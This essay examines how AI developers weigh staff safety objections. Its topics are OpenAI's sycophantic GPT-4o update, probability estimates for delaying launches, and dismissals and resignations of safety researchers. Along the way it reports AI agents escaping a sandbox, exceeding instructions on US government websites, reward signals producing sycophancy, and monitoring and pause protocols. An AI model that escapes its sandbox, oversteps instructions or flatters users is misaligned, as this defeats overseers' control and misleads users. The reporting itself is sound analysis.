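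OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding answers that score well on several signals. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model handled memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

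Before the launch, the model did well on most of the standard sets of test questions. People seemed to like it in A/B tests, which compare a new version with the old one among a small number of users. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, a practice it informally calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers indicated that the model's behavior felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but nobody explicitly flagged it, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy.

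The company then chose the good results over what it describes as "the subjective flags of the expert testers".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later described the launch as "the wrong call" and wrote that the testers had noticed something its other measurements had missed.

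OpenAI overruled its testers but did not suppress their doubts. By its own account, people with the power to hold back the update knew about the doubts and weighed them. The company has not said how many testers had doubts, whether any of them asked for a delay or whether anyone explained the decision to them.

Afterward, OpenAI committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is an impression or a rough measurement and the A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. A tester with a vague worry can now cite the commitment, but the same people still decide whether the worry is strong enough to block a launch.

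### Why numbers beat impressions

Leaders have good reasons to prefer numbers. Two people can run the same test and compare results, and a score from this launch means roughly the same as a score from the last one. "It feels off" could mean that a model is dangerous or only that the tester misses the old tone, and some of OpenAI's testers were complaining about tone. Numbers are also easier to defend. An executive who launches on good test results and turns out to be wrong can show the board those results, while one who delays a launch by a month because of a colleague's bad feeling may never be able to show that the delay was justified.

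But a test result is evidence only about what the test measures. Suppose users prefer the new version for 90% of sound updates and, because people enjoy flattery, for 90% of sycophantic ones too. A good A/B result then doesn't change the chance that an update is sycophantic, however many users took part. Now suppose experienced testers feel uneasy about 50% of sycophantic updates and 10% of sound ones. If one update in ten is sycophantic, their unease raises the chance from 10% to about 36%, so in this invented example a vague impression is better evidence of sycophancy than the precise A/B result.

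OpenAI's A/B tests may have had another weakness. Their measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on such ratings. A model that had learned to win users' approval was likely to get good ratings in the tests too.

Engineers often first notice a new kind of failure as an impression, because nobody has written a test for it yet. At Thiokol, Boisjoly could not quantify his concern about the cold either. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor*, argues that standard documents such as model cards, which describe a model and its test results, strengthen the authority of numbers and push aside what people know from experience. Widder recommends keeping the measurements but stating clearly what they cannot show. A launch review could do this by listing the kinds of failure that no test covered, and could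 include there what the engineer saw in a few dozen sessions.

### When overruling is reasonable

OpenAI learned only after the launch that its testers were right. But if a company delayed every launch that made someone uneasy, it would also delay many safe ones.

Suppose 5 out of 100 launches are dangerous. An experienced tester objects to 80% of the dangerous ones, which is 4, and to 20% of the 95 safe ones, which is 19. That makes 23 objections, of which 4 are right. So even though this tester is quite good, a launch they object to has only a 17% chance of being dangerous.

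Under the rule from the deadline example (*qL* > *D*), waiting then makes sense only if the loss from a dangerous launch would be almost six times the loss from delay. If it is only three times as large, the launch lead should overrule the objection, even though 4 out of 23 such decisions will turn out badly.

Suppose a second, equally accurate tester examines the model independently and also objects. This tester flags 80% of the 4 dangerous launches and 20% of the 19 safe ones, so both testers object to 3.2 dangerous launches and 3.8 safe ones. The chance that the launch is dangerous rises to about 46%, and delaying is worthwhile if the loss from a dangerous launch would be more than about 2.2 times the loss from delay.

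The launch lead can also have someone investigate the first objection. Suppose a quick check gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether the launch is dangerous or safe:

| What the launch lead knows | Dangerous launches | Safe launches | Chance of danger | Delay pays if the loss is more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody objected | 1 | 76 | 1.3% | 77 times its cost |
| One tester objected | 4 | 19 | 17% | 5.8 times |
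| Two independent testers objected | 3.2 | 3.8 | 46% | 2.2 times |
| One objected, and a check confirmed it | 3.6 | 1.9 | 65% | 1.5 times |
| One objected, and a check found nothing | 0.4 | 17.1 | 2.3% | 44 times |

The check makes a doubtful case fairly clear, whether or not it supports the objection. If it takes only an afternoon, running it is almost always better than deciding on the objection alone. This gives even a leader who expects to reject most objections a practical reason to hear them properly.

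The same figures suggest how a sensible leader might stop listening to objections. A leader who overrules all 23 will see 19 launches go well. Each success makes the tester look like someone who worries too much, and the experiments suggest that people then find that tester's next warning less relevant, even though the tester is as good as before.

### What breaks the calculation

The 46% figure holds only if the two testers reached their conclusions separately. If the second tester just read the first one's memo and agreed with it, the chance of danger stays at 17%. In practice, colleagues usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose the second tester, influenced by the first, objects to 90% of the dangerous launches the first one flagged and to 60% of the safe ones. Two objections then mean a 24% chance of danger. Ten signatures on one memo may therefore be weaker evidence of danger than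 two independent reports. To learn more from its testers, a company should collect their views before they talk to each other.

Counting objections can also understate a danger. Hussain and colleagues found that when several people know about a problem, each may leave it to the others to raise. A single objection may therefore mean that five people saw the problem.

Fear also changes these numbers. Suppose speaking up is risky, so the tester keeps weaker doubts private and objects to only 40% of dangerous launches and 4% of safe ones. The company now gets about 6 objections per 100 launches instead of 23, and each means a 34% chance that the launch is dangerous. A leader at a company where people are afraid should therefore take a lone objector more seriously. But 3 of the 5 dangerous launches now go ahead without any objection, compared with 1 before.

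The rule for delay also assumes that waiting removes the danger. If an extra month of work would fix the problem only half the time, a single objection justifies a delay only when the loss would be at least about twelve times the cost of delay. A launch lead who says that a delay would achieve nothing may therefore be right, but only if someone has looked for a fix.

Harms that can't be undone cause the biggest problem. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in about a day, so launching was partly a way of finding out who was right. Nobody can undo an attack on a power grid or take back a released pathogen. If the harm from a dangerous launch would be 1,000 times the harm from delay, waiting makes sense whenever the chance of danger is above 0.1%, and even launches that nobody objected to have a 1.3% chance. At those stakes, the company needs much better evidence of safety than its staff's silence.

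No developer knows its own version of these numbers. To estimate them, it would have to record every objection, including those it overruled, and later check what happened. It would learn little from the launches it delayed, since a fix may have removed the danger. But a few years of records might show whether its testers are wrong 19 times out of 23 or only half the time.

### What engineers can get fixed

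Arithmetic explains when a company should act on a warning, but whether it does also depends on power. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people who had worried about the ethics of software they were asked to work on, and interviewed 21 of them. They had 17 years of coding experience on average and worked in many industries besides AI. Even those in relatively strong positions often could not get their concerns resolved.

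Whether a concern was heard depended a lot on how much of the business it called into question. One engineer found a possible error in safety simulations for construction cranes. Several notorious crane accidents had made everyone nervous about such errors, so the company investigated at once and traced the problem to a data entry mistake.

The same engineer had a very different experience with software that decided who could get certain kinds of insurance. It rounded off the coordinates of people's homes, which would have wrongly excluded some people. He had been flooded himself, and he suggested a third answer besides yes and no, to flag homes near a boundary for another look. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit.

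An objection can also fail without hostility. Another engineer's boss wanted an app to track where employees were. The engineer proposed turning the tracking off whenever someone left the work site. His manager agreed that the company shouldn't monitor people's comings and goings, but rejected the fix as too much work.

Some engineers got further by appealing to the company's interests. A machine learning researcher worried that a system for identifying faces would help with surveillance. He pointed out that the team was too small to build it, and persuaded his managers to build a less intrusive system that only checks whether two pictures show the same person. Another engineer thought that a rushed update to hospital software would endanger patients. He refused to do it and told his manager to discipline or fire him, and management reconsidered whether the update was necessary. An engineer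 who refuses like this must be able to risk losing the job, and interviewees mentioned savings, dependents and work visas as reasons they could or couldn't.

Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had a concern and wanted to talk about it, so their study can't show how often companies listen. In a broader survey of 421 developers, more than half had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). This gives a rough idea of how common such worries are, but people can regret a project without objecting to it.

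The hole in the classifier is more like the crane problem than the insurance one, because the company wants its classifier to work. The engineer can probably get a repair added to someone's to-do list easily. Asking to delay the launch is harder, because that conflicts with the company's revenue and plans. It might help to use a tactic from the interviews and describe the delay as protection against an embarrassing withdrawal like that of April 2025.

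### Pauses and a withheld model

AI developers do sometimes hold back. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several cases, and staff objections played a publicly known part in only one:

| What the company held back | Publicly known cause | Part played by staff objections |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: staff access to a long-running model (disclosed in July) | Failures during staff use | None reported |
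| OpenAI: some training, for two weeks (August) | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability | Not given as a reason |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models (September) | An agent's escape from its sandbox | Not given as a reason |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Concerns about unauthorized behavior | Given as the reason |
| Anthropic: early training of a recent model (disclosed in November) | Need for more security | Unknown |

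The first case involved a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods. A limited number of staff were using it when they saw failures that OpenAI's tests had not covered, and the company paused access. It restored limited access after building new tests and better monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Someone presumably had to report those failures, but it is much easier to report a failure that has already happened than to argue that one might happen.

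The August pause was the first time OpenAI had paused model development over safety, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the break-in had made them more urgent. It had also concluded on August 7 that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A threshold like this can make an objection easier to argue. Anyone who wanted to stop training had only to show that Astra had reached it, rather than persuade executives on the spot that the danger justified stopping.

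OpenAI had also faced growing pressure. After the break-in, prominent safety experts signed a public letter calling for countries to coordinate the pace of AI development, and staff had petitioned in July. OpenAI cited neither as a reason for the pause, so we can only guess whether they influenced it. The pause did not keep Astra off the market for long. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company released it on September 3 with stronger protections against misuse for hacking.

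One of the August changes suggests that an incident can bring about stricter monitoring when a warning, like the two employees' earlier one, apparently could not. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not previously monitored every run in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all such training and tests of its stronger models, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the runs being monitored.

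OpenAI also reversed the burden of proof for its automatic alarms. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the teams on call have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the work. No human objector at the company is known to have that advantage. If the engineer's message about the classifier had the same status, the launch would stop unless somebody could show that the finding was wrong. The rule may be hard to follow, though. In the September escape, staff took two and a half hours to stop the job.

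That escape showed that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). Lawmakers were already pressing AI companies to slow down. Altman had also discussed a voluntary slowdown with staff earlier that month, after resignations and public warnings from former researchers, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that news of the pause came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites. In one incident, agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked. The escape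 gave OpenAI a technical reason to stop, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have stopped without these other pressures.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of staff concerns holding back a model. OpenAI delayed its release on September 28 over concerns its researchers had voiced, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorized behavior. She said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The delay was commercially awkward because OpenAI's annual developer conference was the next day.

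OpenAI had promised after the GPT-4o update that problems in a model's behavior would block a launch, and this looks like that kind of decision. It is still unclear how much courage it required. The researchers may have reported their results through the normal safety review to managers who already agreed with them. The company had also just paused training, and its president was due at a White House meeting on AI the following day, so releasing a model with known problems would have been unusually embarrassing. The same concerns might have carried less weight at a less sensitive time.

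Least is known about Anthropic's delay. In August, the company argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026). In November, a spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed a recent model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, to allow for more security. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports the remark but not who asked for the delay or how long it lasted.

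Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to them, many employees no longer believe that the most powerful unreleased models can be released safely, and some want the companies to stop training new ones. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety. These sources are anonymous and may not be typical, but their accounts suggest that many employees were raising objections while the companies were announcing pauses for other reasons.

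The public record may understate or overstate the influence of staff. A company rarely announces that it moved a launch by three days because an engineer found a flaw, so many successful objections probably never become public. But a company that has to delay a model would rather attribute the delay to its careful researchers than to its critics in Congress.

Staff who win a pause may also find it hard to influence how it ends. The Alignment Forum commentary *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* reports finding no framework that states what conditions a developer must meet before resuming, apart from standards for protecting a model from theft. Companies typically say they will resume once they have reduced the risk to an "acceptable level". An engineer who thinks a pause is ending too early therefore has no agreed standard to cite and has to argue the case again.

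## Telling suppression from ordinary discipline

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' concerns. The same week, it fired three members of its safety staff. They believe the company punished them for their safety work. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information and that it does not fire people for raising concerns.

Suppression can take the form of retaliation, which is harm to someone's job, pay, standing or work because they raised a concern. Most disputes are about whether the concern was the reason for the harm. A researcher who objects to launches may also leak secrets or bully colleagues, and a company may fire them for that as it would anyone else. So an outsider needs to know whether the company would have done the same to someone who behaved identically but never objected, which nobody can observe directly.

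### Contracts, blocked papers and smaller budgets

Dismissal is the most visible form of suppression, but a company can also silence people by contract. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. According to a post on the forum LessWrong cited by AIWI, such agreements had bound more than 500 former employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign and risked losing about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth.

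When the terms became public in May 2024, Altman apologized. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision for doing so, although Vox found his signature on company documents that allowed it. OpenAI then removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and told former employees that it was releasing them from it, except where the promise was mutual. The clause openly forbade criticism, so outsiders did not have to guess its purpose. It covered even opinions based on public information, so protecting trade secrets can't explain it.

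Companies can also stop employees from publishing. In 2020, Google executives blocked a paper by Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's ethical AI team, on the risks of large language models. According to AIWI, her manager had already approved it. Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, said the paper ignored relevant research and had reached the reviewers only a day before the deadline. Gebru set conditions for staying, and Google ended her employment at once. She says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

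Kokotajlo's complaint was less specific. He told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of very advanced AI, and that the communications and lobbying teams had a growing say in what was appropriate. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, found that the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, could produce violent and sexualized pictures. He said that Microsoft's lawyers had told him to delete a public letter about a flaw in the OpenAI model behind Copilot Designer. Microsoft replied that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns under its policies. Jones still worked there when he took the matter to US regulators and senators in 2024. AIWI reports that Microsoft never withdrew the product but did update some of its safety features. Asking an engineer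 not to publicize a flaw before it is fixed can be normal security practice, but it is harder to defend if the engineer has already reported the flaw internally and nobody has fixed it.

Other forms of suppression are harder to notice. Suppose the engineer with the classifier objects to the launch and keeps the job. A month later, the manager stops inviting the engineer to launch meetings, moves two teammates to another project and cuts the engineer's computing allowance by three quarters, so tests that took a day now take four. Each decision has an ordinary explanation, but the engineer will find far fewer flaws. When Jan Leike resigned in 2024 as co-lead of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, he said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

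Reorganizations can have similar effects. OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 after 16 months and gave its leader the title "chief futurist", and later that year it split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* also offers an innocent explanation, that a central team can become a place where people file warnings and forget them, while specialists who sit with the engineers may catch problems earlier. To tell which happened, an outsider would need to know whether the specialists still had a say in launches and as much time and computing power for their tests as before.

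### How often whistleblowers suffer retaliation

Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers for *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. The cases range from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Seventeen of the whistleblowers (57%) definitely suffered retaliation. Another three may have, but the facts were unclear; including them raises the share to 67%.

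Among the 30 people, harassment (27–37%) was more common than unjust dismissal (20–30%), so counting only firings will miss much of the retaliation. Four received death threats. Speaking up hurt the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%.

These rates are probably much higher than the rate among all employees who raise concerns, because people whose employers retaliate are more likely to become well known. Suppose 1,000 employees raise serious concerns and employers retaliate against 100 of them. If 15% of those 100 become well known but only 1% of the others do, the public lists will contain 15 people who faced retaliation and 9 who didn't. Retaliation then appears in 62.5% of the listed cases, although the true rate is 10%. The lists also omit 85 of the 100 people who faced retaliation.

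Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample favors famous cases and includes only people who got their information out. At least 83% of the whistleblowers eventually went to someone outside the organization, so most were in a more serious conflict than an engineer who tells a launch lead about a classifier. At the other extreme, England's hospital guardians record bad treatment in only 2.9% of cases, though they probably miss many others. The rate at AI developers could be almost anywhere between the rates in these two sources, and even an accurate rate would not show whether a particular dismissal was retaliation.

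### Five tests an outsider can apply

Timing is the easiest thing to check. A dismissal soon after an objection is more suspicious if the person rarely objects. If a safety researcher raises a concern every two months on average, at random times, there is about a 39% chance that they raised one in the month before any given date. For an employee who objects once every four years, the chance is about 2%. Timing is therefore weak evidence when raising concerns is part of someone's job.

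Timing also can't show which of two possible causes led to a dismissal if both came before it. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* summarizes an early 2026 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a top safety executive, after she opposed its plan to allow AI erotica on ChatGPT. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male coworker, an accusation she called "absolutely false".

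It also helps to know whether the employer gave its reasons in writing. A written reason is hard to change later, and the employee can answer it. But companies that hire at will don't need a reason to dismiss someone, and their lawyers may advise them to put little on paper. Suppose employers give no written reasons in 90% of retaliatory dismissals and 60% of ordinary ones. An outsider who thought retaliation and ordinary discipline equally likely, and then learned that the employer gave no written reason, should raise the chance of retaliation only from 50% to 60%.

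The company's treatment of other people who did the same thing is usually more informative. Google complained that Gebru's paper went to review too close to its deadline, but her colleagues said papers often went to review at similarly short notice. If they were right, the short notice alone does not explain why Google blocked hers. Judging Google's other complaint, that she ignored relevant research, would require comparing her paper with others that had similar gaps.

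A company has a stronger case that it was enforcing ordinary discipline if the rule existed before the employee acted. In 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Silicon UK reported that the firings followed an internal investigation, but that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

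Aschenbrenner later said he had asked three outside researchers for comments on a document about safety after removing sensitive details, and that colleagues commonly did this. He also said that OpenAI had been angry about a memo on its weak security that he had shared with board members. OpenAI replied that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal and that it disagreed with many of his claims. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, rightly labels the details as true "at least according to Leopold". If colleagues did routinely share such documents, a written ban would be weaker evidence of ordinary discipline, because managers can use a rule that nobody enforces to fire whomever they like. Aschenbrenner was also an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman, so internal politics may have mattered more than safety or leaks.

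Finally, an outsider can ask who reviewed the decision. A court can make both sides produce evidence, unlike an internal investigator who reports to the executives the employee criticized. According to AIWI, Lukasz Krupski faced surveillance and sanctions after he reported safety concerns at Tesla. He won two court cases and about £10,000 but still could not find work.

A company could pass all five tests and still be retaliating. A search of every employee's messages might find that 30% of employees had broken a policy. A company that searches only its critics' messages will therefore have solid, documented grounds for each dismissal, but will dismiss only critics. To rule this out, an outsider has to compare whom the company investigated as well as whom it fired.

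### What a company may keep secret

All AI developers have information they are right to protect. If the engineer posted online how to get past the classifier or how an agent escaped from a sandbox, attackers could use it that day. Rivals would pay a lot for the design of an unreleased model, and customers expect their data to stay private.

Secrecy can help people object. An engineer who expects internal memos to leak to the press may write vaguer ones. And companies will be slower to let in outside evaluators if they can't trust staff to respect the agreed limits on what the evaluators see.

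A developer can therefore reasonably forbid staff to publish the method and fire someone who does. But the same reasons don't justify stopping the engineer from telling a colleague who could repair the classifier or a regulator who could act. A confidentiality rule is easier to defend if it covers only information whose release would do harm and leaves staff some way to reach someone who can fix the problem. OpenAI's old non-disparagement terms didn't meet the first condition, because they covered opinions as well as secrets.

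Even a fair rule can frighten people when the company enforces it. AIWI lists an anonymous report from February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT that could search internal messages, email and documents, and used it to find out which employees had access to information in leaked news stories. Companies have good reason to trace leaks, but the same tool could help identify someone who told a journalist about rushed safety tests. AIWI relied on public sources and did not ask the companies for their side.

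### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which examined the company's records of the incident with another research organization, Redwood Research. Jasmine Wang was a program manager who co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases. She had also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety can catch up. The July petition, which 394 OpenAI employees signed, adopted the term.

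The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on October 1. OpenAI said at the time that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The next day, *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (Tech Times UK, 2026) mentioned reports that some of the material may have gone to an outside AI safety organization.

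A week later, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source for a September article in The Information about a technique that might make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They say the leak hurt their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such techniques. They also believe they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

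Korbak wrote on X that the head of safety told him OpenAI no longer trusted him, and a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said the only reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR, and that he received no details and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak was trying to follow them.

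Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. According to the letter, he coordinated with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he says OpenAI told him on his exit call that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property. He denies leaking it and called the firing "pretextual".

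Wang's case is about an executive's email inbox, which she had received access to for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but IT didn't. The executive's messages appeared mixed in with her own. She says that when she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

OpenAI disputes this account. It announced on October 9 that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). In a further note, its research leaders said the company had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to a Daily Caller story reposted in Welborn's *OpenAI Says Three Fired Safety Researchers Got The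 Boot* (2026).

OpenAI told NPR that the three fired researchers had each broken policy more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics. It also denied that the firings "were about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News paraphrased it in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), and said its work required a high degree of trust. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and told staff that the company does not fire people for raising concerns.

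### What the tests can and can't settle

The timing fits both accounts. OpenAI fired the three about a month after METR's report on the break-in and after The Information's article. It might have acted around then whether it was angry about the report or looking for a leak.

The lack of written reasons counts somewhat against OpenAI, if Korbak's account is right. OpenAI may have refused to publish details because they would reveal the information it wanted to protect, but it could still have explained its reasons to the three privately, as Balesni asked. The three also mention a rumor that they had shared a memo meant for the board, and say that nobody at OpenAI asked them about it. If the memo influenced the decision, the investigation skipped a basic step, but the memo may have played no part.

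OpenAI's January policy already listed unauthorized disclosure to third parties as misconduct. But Korbak and Balesni had to talk to outsiders for their work, so the dispute is about what OpenAI had authorized them to share. Even a policy that was clear in general could have left Korbak guessing what was allowed in the middle of an unprecedented investigation. Wang's case is different because everyone knows not to read an executive's mail without permission. The questions there are whether she opened the message by accident, as she says, and whether OpenAI found anything else.

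Outsiders don't know how OpenAI treated other employees who talked to METR or kept access to an inbox by mistake. Hundreds of staff signed the pacing petition, and the company is not known to have fired them, so support for pacing alone probably doesn't explain the dismissals. OpenAI could still have singled out a few prominent people.

OpenAI carried out the investigation itself. The three sent their letter to bodies that could in principle have checked the result, including the board's Safety and Security Committee, but it is unclear whether any of those bodies had reviewed the dismissals.

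If the three are right about how OpenAI fired them, it treated them badly. That doesn't show why it fired them, because companies also handle justified dismissals badly. OpenAI might have had good grounds to fire one of them but not another.

METR was among the evaluators that signed agreements with OpenAI in November, which makes one of the researchers' fears less plausible, that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its work with METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised on September 12. The agreements also reveal little about OpenAI's motives in October, since public attention to the firings may have made it harder to drop METR.

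The most important facts are still private: what the three shared, who had approved it, and what OpenAI meant by a breach beyond the letter. An independent reviewer could read the messages and report whether they broke a rule, without publishing any secrets. Even then, the motive might be hard to establish, because one executive may have cared only about the breach while another was glad to be rid of a critic.

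### Why justified dismissals can silence people too

Korbak and colleagues worry most about the employees who are still at OpenAI. They write that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, everyone is "left guessing where the line is". This uncertainty could discourage colleagues who saw the firings from raising objections. The evidence for this comes mainly from the three who were fired, who have an interest in the matter, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. But the effect is plausible even if OpenAI was right to fire all three.

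In the earlier formula, an engineer whose launch lead often listens speaks up because *pB* is 3 and *rC* is only 2. The chance of personal harm, *r*, is 0.1. Suppose the company then fires three people for sharing information with outsiders. The engineer trusts the company's account completely and doesn't think retaliation has become more likely. But discussing the classifier with an outside evaluator now seems to carry an extra 0.08 chance of breaking a rule the engineer doesn't fully understand. That raises *r* to 0.18 and *rC* to 3.6, which is more than *pB*, so the engineer keeps quiet.

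An engineer who suspects retaliation will raise the estimate further. Wang wrote that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". Colleagues who believe her may also avoid raising objections that involve no confidential information.

Confidentiality rules are meant to deter some disclosures, and OpenAI would presumably welcome fewer leaks of its designs. It loses useful warnings only when staff can't tell which disclosures are forbidden. The three asked the company to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. A written rule on what staff may share with METR, and who can approve it, would remove most of the extra 0.08 without requiring OpenAI to reveal why it fired anyone.

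## Resignations, petitions and leaks

Engineers who expect their company to ignore or punish an objection can quit, sign a public letter with colleagues or talk to a reporter. Staff at AI developers have done all of these since 2024, and much of what outsiders know about disagreements inside the companies comes from those staff.

### What the threat of leaving can do

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organization people depend on gets worse, they can leave, which he called exit, or complain in the hope of improving it, which he called voice. He argued that managers listen more closely to people who could leave. But if leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go first, and the organization loses its best critics. Hirschman had seen this happen to Nigeria's railways, which stayed bad as their most demanding customers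 switched to trucks instead of complaining. Loyalty can help by keeping critics in the organization long enough to be heard.

AI researchers are scarce, well paid and wanted by rivals, so their threats to leave should count for a lot. In the earlier example, a launch lead delays a launch if *qL* > *D*. If overruling an engineer might also make the engineer quit, the lead should delay if

*qL* + *xR* > *D*

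Here *x* is the chance that the engineer quits over the decision, and *R* is the company's loss if that happens. A week before launch, with *L* at 100 and *D* at 40, the lead needed a 40% chance that the flaw was serious. If *x* is 0.3 and *R* is 50, because the engineer would take rare skills to a rival, a 25% chance is enough. If the engineer is easy to replace and *R* is only 5, the lead still needs 38.5%.

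The threat to resign gives an objection more weight without making it more likely to be right. It works best for people the company needs in order to ship products. An executive who sees a safety researcher mainly as someone who slows launches may put *R* close to zero.

The most successful resignation threat at an AI developer was the OpenAI staff letter that helped bring Altman back in November 2023, and it didn't concern a launch. The board had to take the threat seriously because Microsoft had offered the employees jobs, and investors were also pressing for Altman's return, according to Fortune (2025). A dozen safety researchers who objected to a launch couldn't threaten departures on that scale.

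A hypothetical safety team of ten illustrates Hirschman's worry about losing the best critics. Suppose three members would each object to a dangerous launch half the time, and the other seven only 5% of the time. If they decide independently, there is about a 9% chance that nobody objects. If the three leave, that chance rises to 70%, and replacing them with three people like the other seven lowers it only to 60%.

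### Leike, Coxon and Robinson

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team together, left the company in May 2024. Leike wrote that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for quite some time before reaching a breaking point. According to Lawfare, OpenAI had publicly pledged 20% of its computing power to the team, but the team struggled to get enough. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported his complaint that OpenAI had put products before safety culture.

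Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The company dissolved the team almost immediately, and later that month its board set up a safety committee. Lawfare took the team's dissolution as a sign that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously, though a company might well reorganize a team that had just lost both its leaders.

By Fortune's count, another eight of OpenAI's safety researchers had left by August. That fits Hirschman's worry, but many of them kept speaking out. Leike and two of the eight, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Todor Markov, now work at Anthropic, and a third, John Schulman, is at Thinking Machines. All four signed the July 2026 petition on pacing AI development. Their voices may have helped their new employers, but a researcher at Anthropic can't delay a launch at OpenAI.

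Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had researched how to train models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. His only publicly known step before leaving was to sign the July petition. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly." He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff understood them but were locked in a race.

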